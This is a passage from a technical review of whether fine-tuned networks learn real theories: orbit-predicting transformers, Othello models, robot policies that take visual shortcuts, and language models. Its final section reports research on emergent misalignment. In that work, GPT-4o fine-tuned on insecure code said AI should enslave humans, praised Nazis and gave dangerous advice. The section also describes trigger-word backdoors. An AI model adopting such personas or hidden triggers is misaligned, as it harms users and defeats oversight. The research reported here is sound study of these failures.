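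Kepler's ellipses give the right answer for any lone planet orbiting a star, including planets nobody has seen, so they are not a shortcut. They are the intended rule for that one task, but they are not a transferable theory like Newton's laws.

### From orbits to forces

The network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 109 million parameters. Each simulated system had one to ten planets, and the data gave their positions every week or every six months. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network predicted the next position much as a language model predicts the next word.

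The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that predictions account for all the variation. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little in one step. Judging by the errors in the paper, predicting that every planet stays where it is would already score above 0.99. But the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this simple prediction's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

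Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet as an arrow. They used the eight planets of our solar system, supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and scaled the forces so that the largest one on each planet was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The network still did badly on this scaled version, where the correct arrow points at the sun and has length (closest distance / current distance)². For the Earth, whose orbit is nearly circular, this length only varies between about 0.94 and 1.

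In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it to predict the unscaled size of the force in 10,000 one-planet systems. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions.

| Sample | Fitted formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
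| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles the law of gravity, and three leave out distance. For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

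### How fair the test was

The oracle had a large advantage over the network. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also takes more force to accelerate, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The network saw only orbits, so it could not have worked out the planet's mass, which affects the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by supplying the true force at two points on every test orbit. The oracle knew the masses and averaged the forces at the two most similar training points, and the researchers tested it on points with close matches. Its success shows that the formula search works when the predictions are good, but not that a network could have made good predictions from the orbits.

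Two other results weaken this objection. The arrows for our own solar system did not depend on the masses, and the network failed on those too. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion and one could in principle work them out. The formula fitted to that network's force predictions was m₁/e^r, which at least gets weaker with distance but is still wrong.

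Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this. All five came from a single fine-tuned network, and if no short formula fits its predictions well, the search may return a different poorly fitting one each time. The values given by the formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 can't vary by more than a factor of two, while the planets' masses alone vary by a factor of 10,000, so either these formulas fit poorly or the network's predictions hardly varied.

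### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network that cannot predict it might still have learned something Newtonian. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which checks what kinds of rule a pretrained network learns when fine-tuned on a few examples.

One of their examples is a counter that moves along a row of five squares, starting on square 1. It can step right (R), step left (L) or stay put. The sequences R R and R R R L both end on square 3, while R ends on square 2. The counter's final square is the true state, and it determines which moves are possible next.

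To run the probe on a network trained on such sequences, one labels each square 0 or 1 by coin toss. One then fine-tunes the network on a few sequences, each paired with the label of its final square, and collects its answers for other sequences. One repeats this many times, with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the network each time.

If the network extrapolates from the counter's position, it should give R R and R R R L the same answer in every round, because both end on the same square. It should give R and R R different answers in about half the rounds, because they end on squares 2 and 3, whose coins differ that often. A network that used only the last move could give different answers to R R and R R R L, and would always give the same answer to R and R R.

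Vafa and colleagues ran 100 rounds with 100 labelled examples each. In the table, "same" measures how consistently sequences in the same state get the same answer, and "different" measures how well the answers separate sequences in different states. For both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Long short-term memory (LSTM) is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

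| Network | Squares: same | Squares: different | Othello: same | Othello: different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

After pretraining, both networks always predicted a legal next move on the row of squares, but the transformer often produced different outputs for sequences that ended on the same square. Scores were high for rows of two squares and fell as the rows got longer.

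For the orbits, the researchers replaced the coin tosses with random linear combinations of the masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

### Enough of the board to know the legal moves

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips any lines of the opponent's discs that it traps. A network given only the list of moves has to work out the board. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored no better on the probe than a transformer with no pretraining.

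Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned only what was needed to predict the next move. Two different boards can allow the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network to reconstruct the board, it often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The transformer also did better on the probe at separating boards with different legal moves (0.63) than boards with the same ones (0.46). All five types of network they tested had this gap.

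This makes sense given how the networks trained. The list of moves is available at every step, so a network can work out the legal moves from scratch each time and never needs a complete board. However, boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a network with a slightly imprecise representation of the whole board would also confuse them more often than other boards.

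Another result in the paper is more favourable to the networks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to answer three new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. Pretraining on Othello games helped the transformer considerably:

| Question | Not pretrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
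| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

This is transfer to a different task that depends on the same facts, which the block models didn't manage. The result seems to conflict with the transformer's poor probe scores. A likely reason is that the probe labels boards at random, so two boards that differ by one disc can have opposite labels. A disc count, by contrast, is still nearly right if the network has a few squares wrong. Failing the probe therefore doesn't rule out useful partial knowledge. Networks with better probe scores did tend to do better on the new questions, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.97.

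### Tokens that do not form a map

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received the coordinates. Each coordinate is divided into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more similar than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn from data which positions are close together.

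Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. They used a linear probe to read each token's coordinate from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from these readings broke up into four fuzzy clusters. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate accurate distances, and the law of gravity depends on distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings might store positions in a way that a linear probe can't read. This seems likely, since the network predicted orbits so precisely.

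In experiments with simple waves, they measured how the map depends on the number of tokens V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, using seven times as many tokens takes about 9.5 times as much data to get an equally good map. The formula was fitted to small networks with at most 1,024 tokens, and adding data helped less at larger scales.

The obvious remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to small errors, which accumulate when a network continues from its own predictions until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to predict from imperfect ones. With the right noise level, ordinary numbers gave better predictions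 than tokens for every amount of data they tried.

### Ellipses or forces, depending on the context

These changes produced a network whose internal model was closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. With 100 past positions as input, linear probes could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues limited the input to two positions, the probes could instead read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

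A short calculation shows why two positions favour forces. In their simulations, the sun sits at the origin and the strength of its gravity is always 1. If the planet's last two positions are r₀ and r₁, and Δt is the time between observations, its next position is approximately

r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ − Δt² · r₁/|r₁|³.

The term 2r₁ − r₀ continues the planet's motion in a straight line, and the remaining term adds the sun's pull. For example, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step of Δt = 0.2. In the next step, a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull at this distance is 1, so it shifts the planet by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

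A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit. To predict accurately, it has to add the effect of the sun's pull to straight-line motion, or do something equivalent, so it is unsurprising that the probes found the force.

### Whether this supplies the physics in advance

Liu and colleagues describe their changes as simple, general assumptions: nearby points should look alike, small errors should not ruin predictions, and the immediate past should matter most. None of these assumptions involves gravity or an inverse-square law. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it.

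Still, choosing two positions supplies part of the answer. Liu and colleagues chose that number because in Newtonian mechanics a planet's position and velocity determine its future, and two positions are enough to estimate both. Someone who didn't already know this would have had no good reason to choose two. Someone choosing by prediction error would have preferred 100 positions, because the network with 100 made more accurate long-range predictions.

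The number also depends on all their simulated suns pulling equally hard, whereas the stars in the original experiment varied tenfold in mass. If mass varies, the same two positions could lead to different next positions, so a network would need at least a third position to estimate the star's pull.

So the reply explains some of the original failure, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network would learn Newton's laws by predicting orbits. It also relies on linear probes, which can find information that a network doesn't use, as they did in the block models. Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune their two-position network to predict forces or run the inductive bias probe on it, so nobody knows whether it would pass the tests the original network failed.

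The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says that the law of gravity is impossible to learn without such assumptions. This is too strong, and Liu's own blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, suggests another way. Liu argues that when a network trains on a single task, several descriptions of the world may work equally well. The post suggests adding tasks where ellipses fail, such as chaotic motion, so that only something like Newton's laws would work on all of them.

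### Language models and unfamiliar laws

All these networks started from random weights and learned about one domain, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning a general model. They test whether learning to predict produces a theory. A language model has already read about Newton's law, so the question is whether it uses the law.

Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of this, without fine-tuning, on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin and gave an "outcome" for ten of them. The model had to supply the remaining outcomes without being told that they were forces.

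The inverse-square law makes this easy. In the sample prompt, the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.06, −7.01) and 2.909 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying either by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the outcome should therefore be about 0.0212/656.5, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' answers were poor. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports fitted laws in which the force is proportional to m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and to 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. None of these laws includes distance. But the test had only five solar systems, and the true forces differed much more between systems than within most of them. A formula that contains only a mass can fit such data fairly well, so we can't conclude much from the missing distance.

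In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha tried to repeat Kepler's discovery with ChatGPT Pro. The data were 30 years of simulated observations of the sun and a Mars-like planet, disguised as measurements from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes, the model had considered a pattern equivalent to planets circling the sun, but it never reached ellipses. This was one informal run with a misleading description, and Panchekha suspects that the way the angles were presented may have made the task too hard.

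Later tests let models carry out experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has a model investigate 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws, such as gravity that fades faster than normal or hidden particles. The model chooses where to place test particles, observes how they move, and submits an explanation along with a program that predicts their motion. It passes only if both are good. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds with one attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, respectively.

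GPT-5.5 made the more accurate predictions, but its explanations scored slightly lower on average. Its predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, while its explanations barely improved after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested newer models on 118 problems from current research. In one version, they changed the structure of a published formula, and the model had to discover the new formula by querying a simulator. Recovering only the published formula scores 50 out of 100. GPT-6 averaged 72, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59 and GPT-5.5 averaged 58, so the best model often found at least part of the change.

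In the other version, models proposed formulas for real data, and Huang and colleagues scored each formula on how well it predicted new data and on whether it made scientific sense. The two scores were nearly unrelated. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one also made more scientific sense only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated. On a problem in nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula included a peak that doesn't exist.

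None of these tests involved fine-tuning a language model on physics, so they don't show whether training would help. Wiemann and colleagues expect that RL could raise scores on their benchmark, because models pass many more worlds in five attempts than in one, which would give RL successes to reward. They caution that a higher score would not show that a model had improved at scientific discovery in general.

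## Robot policies fine-tuned on a few scenes

The orbit network learned to predict positions but not the forces behind them. A robot's task often requires learning much less than a law of physics. To pick up a bowl, the robot mainly has to locate it, and researchers can move the bowl to test whether the robot does.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Most VLAs start as a vision-language model (VLM), because developers hope that what it learned from images and text will carry over to robotics. They then pretrain the model on robot data from many sources and fine-tune it on the tasks they want. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, output movements as tokens. Others, such as Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successor π0.5, add a smaller network called an action expert, which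 takes the VLM's activations as input and produces a series of movements at once.

Robot policies are usually fine-tuned by supervised learning on demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the task, and the model learns to reproduce each movement from the images and the instruction.

Much of this research uses LIBERO, a simulator with a robot arm and household objects. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes LIBERO's four suites of tasks. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot must do with the same objects in the same layout, and Long combines all three variations in longer tasks. LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations of each task.

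### Familiar tasks with something changed

Leading VLAs succeed on more than 90% of LIBERO's tests, but the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by barely visible shifts in the objects' positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes larger changes, one kind at a time. The table shows average success on the Goal suite, from the project's *LIBERO PRO Webpage*.

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
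|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Colour, size or look of the objects | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Positions of the objects | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Wording of the instruction | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| The task | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The surroundings | 98% | 39% | 46% |

The changed tasks used only objects and actions from the training data, such as picking up the bowl instead of the bottle. The 38% for π0.5 is an average over tasks it nearly always completed and tasks it never completed. When the objects were moved, it put the cream cheese in the bowl 98% of the time but never put the bowl on the plate. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target object or replaced the instruction with nonsense, the robot arm followed nearly the same path as before.

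Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on seven kinds of change across all four suites. Three of them show the range of results:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting position of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
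| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, which is debatable for the camera, since some tests moved it by tens of degrees or doubled its distance. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored 16.8% when the main camera moved.

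The layout scores are much higher than the 0% in LIBERO-PRO partly because they combine tests that add objects to the table with tests that move the target. Several models, including π0, handled the extra objects well, but success dropped sharply when the target's position changed.

### What the instruction contributes

Rewording the instruction hurt performance less than most other changes. Either the models could handle the new wording or they were not using the instruction much. To test this, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero and the arm tended to reach for the original object. They concluded that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

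OpenVLA must use the instruction on the Goal suite, where many tasks share one scene. A model that ignored it would do the same thing every time and fail most of the tasks, but OpenVLA scored 98%. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The success rate of π0 was then 43.4% on the Object suite and 2.2% on Goal. With the paper's steering method and the same generic command, π0 reached 96.2% on Object but only 5.4% on Goal. The scene is therefore enough to identify the task in the Object suite, so training there does little to make the model use the instruction.

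Even when a model uses the instruction, it may do so only to choose among memorized movements. To test for this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked six vision-language-action models (VLAs) for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to the location from the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST (a version that outputs movements as tokens) and usually π0.5 used the instruction to select a memorized location, going to where the requested object had been during training even though it was now somewhere else.

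When Zhang and colleagues moved the target but kept the instruction the same, π0.5 reached it in 42 of 200 attempts, while the other five policies almost never did. The instruction can affect π0.5's movement through the part of the network that processes the image, which can use the object's name to help locate it, or directly through the action expert. The researchers blocked each route separately and used a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases. Blocking the image route reduced successful reaches from 29 to 0, while blocking the direct route raised them to 64. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts without the direct route, so the usual test does not reveal that this route does harm.

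The model could therefore often find the object, but a memorized association overrode its visual input. This evidence is stronger than the linear probe results for the block models, because blocking the route changed the robot's behavior.

Some models had already lost an ability before they were fine-tuned on LIBERO. In the VLM underlying all three π models, attention from an object's name follows the object when it moves. After pretraining on robot data, π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability, while π0.5 had kept it.

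### When the camera gives away the task

These tests show that models rely on shortcuts, but they don't show which feature of the training data causes the shortcuts. Xing, Luo and colleagues investigated this in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) by building the shortcut themselves. They used tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite, where the robot has to put a bowl on a plate, following an instruction that gives the bowl's location.

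The training data consisted of two sub-datasets, each with its own set of bowl positions and its own range of camera viewpoints. The tests paired each set of positions with the other set's viewpoints, so a model that had learned to go by the viewpoint would reach for the wrong place.

They varied the width of each range of viewpoints and, separately, the distance between the centres of the two ranges. They also varied the number of bowl positions in each sub-dataset, from one to five, and whether the two sets of positions were mixed together or kept apart. People watched videos of the tests and scored each attempt from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (a clear shortcut).

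One of the three models, π0, had already been pretrained on a large amount of robot data and was fine-tuned here with LoRA. The other two started without robot pretraining. When the sub-datasets were narrow enough or far enough apart, all three models relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. As the researchers added variety or reduced the distance, the shortcut score fell before success rose above zero, so a model apparently has to rely less on the shortcut before it can learn the task. The experiment gives no general threshold in degrees, because the researchers chose the viewpoints to capture this transition and used different settings for different models.

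The two viewpoint measures were not fully independent either, because widening both ranges around fixed centres brings their edges closer together. Part of the benefit of variety may therefore have come from the smaller gap.

More variety can even hurt performance. The researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, so each viewpoint identified a single task. Success on the swapped tests then fell to zero for MiniVLA, one of the other models.

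### Why separate collections create shortcuts

Xing and colleagues explain this with information theory. Let u be something the task depends on, such as the bowl's position, and v something it does not, such as the viewpoint. They measure how closely the two are linked in the training data by

Ī = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a quantity is, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Both are in bits. Ī is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. For two sub-datasets of equal size with nothing in common, and with u and v independent within each,

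Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of u and v in both sub-datasets. If each has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and Ī is 1/3.

The viewpoint still identifies an example's sub-dataset with certainty, but it no longer shows which of the four positions the bowl is in, so the model has to learn that from the instruction or the image.

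A second formula gives an upper limit on Ī that falls to zero as the sub-datasets come to share all their viewpoints and positions. The proof only works if the shared values are equally common in both, and without that balance the shortcut can remain. Suppose both contain the same two viewpoints and the same two positions, but the first uses viewpoint 1 in 90% of its examples and position 1 in 90%, while the second uses each in only 10%. The formula gives a limit of zero, yet across all the data the viewpoint predicts the position correctly 82% of the time.

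The distance between sub-datasets matters for the same reason that the size of a feature matters in the logistic regression example. If the sub-datasets look very different but have similar instructions, the visual difference produces larger gradients.

Open X-Embodiment is a collection of over a million robot recordings. Laboratories recorded its sub-datasets separately, and most contain fewer than ten tasks. Xing and colleagues found that only 3.7% of the pairs of sub-datasets they examined had any task in common. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, which is a task from a different sub-dataset.

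Another experiment tested a remedy on a real arm, using two cameras and a different object for each. After fine-tuning on 20 demonstrations from each camera, π0 succeeded in 20% of tests with the objects swapped between cameras. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised this to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. Generating artificial views from the other camera raised it to 55%. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but adding the third object clearly improved success with the first two, even though their own demonstrations had not changed.

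Whether a policy learns the shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the viewpoint experiment with more models in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. With the viewpoints far apart, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of the swapped tests and never succeeded. SmolVLA, a much smaller model trained on the same data, never took the shortcut but succeeded only 10% of the time, so it avoided the shortcut without reliably learning the task.

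### Losing skills the policy already had

Fine-tuning can also make a policy lose skills it already had. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, started with a version of π0 that could already do many LIBERO tasks and fine-tuned it on one new task at a time. It got better at the new task and steadily worse at the others. After enough training, it got worse at the new task too. A lower learning rate slowed the loss of earlier skills but also reduced success when the researchers changed the new task's scene.

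The same happened with real robots. The researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST to wipe a whiteboard or put plates in a drying rack, using 50 and 100 demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning methods scored about 70% to 80% in the familiar setting but only 30% to 50% on average with new objects, backgrounds or camera positions.

Their remedy, RETAIN, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after.

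The merged policy is the original one at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. Values in between raised the scores in new settings to over 60% for the plates and nearly 80% for the whiteboard. The merged policies also did about as well as the original on 44 other tasks. Averaging differs from stopping training early, because the weights follow a curved path during fine-tuning and the average lies off that path.

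In LIBERO, merging only the language model's weights worked about as well as merging all the weights. This fits the idea that fine-tuning damages useful general features, as in the image classifiers that Kumar and colleagues studied. But Yadav and colleagues say they do not fully understand why merging works. The scores gave partial credit, came from ten trials per setting, and depended on a value of α chosen using one of the changed scenes.

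RETAIN works without anyone having to identify the cue the policy relies on. The demonstrations teach the new movement, but most of the ability to perform it in other scenes comes from the original policy's pretraining. Merging helped more in changed scenes when that policy had trained on more robot data, and its advantage was smaller in LIBERO, where the original policy had seen only 117 scenes.

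### What the newer remedies add

The most direct remedy is more varied data. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 recordings from altered LIBERO scenes. The success rate after a camera change rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but after a change in the arm's starting position it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. As with joint training on both tower tasks, a model can learn to handle the cases its new data cover without becoming robust in general.

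Gerigk and colleagues changed the training rather than the data. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features, while the part of the network that produces those features learns to make this difficult. The instruction then becomes a more reliable indicator of the task than the image features. In the viewpoint experiment, π0's success on the swapped tests rose from 0% to 48% and its use of the shortcut fell from 99% to 0%, with almost no loss on the original combinations. The method was less reliable for π0.5. One of three training runs kept the shortcut, and average success on the original combinations fell from 66% to 45%.

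Task scrubbing also worked when the cue was a background or the colour of a cup, so it isn't specific to viewpoints. But in every test, the researchers used just two tasks and tied a visual cue to them. The results show that task scrubbing can remove that kind of cue, but they provide little evidence about whether the policy could do anything new.

Zhang and colleagues based a fix on their blocking experiment that needs no training. While π0.5 computes a movement, their method strengthens the influence of the route through the image and removes that of the direct route. On Object tasks with moved targets, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The method corrects one known shortcut by making better use of an ability π0.5 already had. It would presumably not help π0, which did not reach moved objects even with the direct route blocked.

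The best evidence for broader competence comes from *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They argue that an untrained action expert picks up visual shortcuts because each robot recording contains many images and movements but only one instruction. They therefore train the action expert without instructions first, to learn which movements make sense in a scene, and then add language. Averaged over LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes in all four suites, their policy succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 0% for π0 and OpenVLA.

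In a separate pick-and-place test, it succeeded with 84% of unfamiliar objects, compared with 70% for π0.5. When the surroundings were unfamiliar too, the scores were 58% and 50%. These gains go beyond any one cue, but they come from pretraining on a large robot dataset before the final fine-tuning. The tests also measure only whether the robot can find the right object and put it in the right place, which requires far less physical knowledge than predicting whether a stack of those objects would fall.

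## Narrow training that changes behaviour widely

The robot policies, the block models and BERT all learned less from fine-tuning than their developers wanted, but large language models sometimes learn more than intended. Researchers have fine-tuned them on a few thousand examples of one narrow task and found that their answers to unrelated questions changed too.

### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that neither the request nor the answer mentioned. One answer copied a file and then gave every user of the computer permission to change the copy.

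On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. Unexpectedly, it also sometimes gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated these answers for harm and classed about 20% as misaligned. In some, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans or praised Nazi ideology. In others, it gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

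The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, it stayed below 10%. These figures come from eight questions that the researchers selected, so they don't measure how often such a model would cause harm in ordinary use.

Three controls narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so but didn't show the broader change, whereas the insecure-code models typically kept refusing such requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the broader change depends on the intent the answers imply, not just on their content.

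The persona selection model, a proposal from researchers at Anthropic, is one way to make this precise. As *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a language model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and later training shifts probability among them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives 1% of its probability to a malicious assistant, which writes insecure code 80% of the time, and 99% to a careful one, which does so 5% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 0.80/0.05 = 16, so three examples raise them from 1:99 to about 41:1. If the user asked for insecure code, both assistants would write it and the odds wouldn't change, which matches the controls.

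An assistant that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well would fit the 6,000 examples just as well as the malicious one. The explanation therefore works only if the model assigned the otherwise well-behaved assistant a much lower probability before fine-tuning. That is plausible for a model trained on human writing, but the experiments didn't measure it.

So the training data fit both a narrow rule and a broad one, which is another case of underspecification, and training often produced the broad rule. Emergent misalignment and shortcut learning can both happen because training settles on whichever rule is easiest for the network to learn, even though they look like opposites. The broad rule may be easier for a network that already represents malicious characters.

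Better-chosen training data can keep the model from learning the broad rule. When the training answers contained insecure code only if a trigger word appeared in the request, the model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. Betley and colleagues summarize a 2025 follow-up in which Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless examples. The wider change appeared only when at least 75% of the code was insecure.

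The strength of the change also depends on how the question is asked. Asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, the researchers instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting 14,927 sequences, which often contained numbers like 666. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers mostly when the wording of the questions resembled the number task. Testing only the plain questions would have underestimated the change.

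The behaviour that spreads can also be harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by citing the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The old names fit a rule about birds alone, but they were also what someone from the 19th century would have written.

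### Facts that spread and facts that do not

There is some evidence that fine-tuning can spread knowledge, which a theory requires, as well as changes in manner. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on scattered pieces of evidence for a fact that no training example stated. In one task, the examples gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. Suppose it was about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,110 km from Rome. Any one of these distances leaves a circle of possible places, but together they point to Paris. The fine-tuned model could state that the city was Paris and use this to answer further questions, without written reasoning or any examples in the prompt.

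Other models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers x and f(x) could write out a definition of f and compute its inverse. For example, if f(x) is 3x + 2, a model could answer 4 when given 14, although it was trained only to go from x to f(x).

This is real transfer, as with the Othello networks, but it was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated structures. The hidden facts were also things the models could already describe. A model that has read about Paris many times only has to learn that the unnamed city is Paris, and it can then use everything else it knows about Paris.

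Models often fail at a much simpler inference, which is reversing a fact they have learned. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the name first, models asked who had composed *Abyssal Melodies* were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap without any fine-tuning. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time.

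The training objective helps to explain this. If the name comes first, SFT increases π(title | name), the probability of the title given the name. The reverse question depends on π(name | title), which the loss doesn't include. In a consistent set of probabilities the two are linked by

π(name | title) = π(title | name) · π(name) / π(title),

so raising one would normally raise the other. But nothing forces a network's answers to obey this equation, and in these experiments they didn't.

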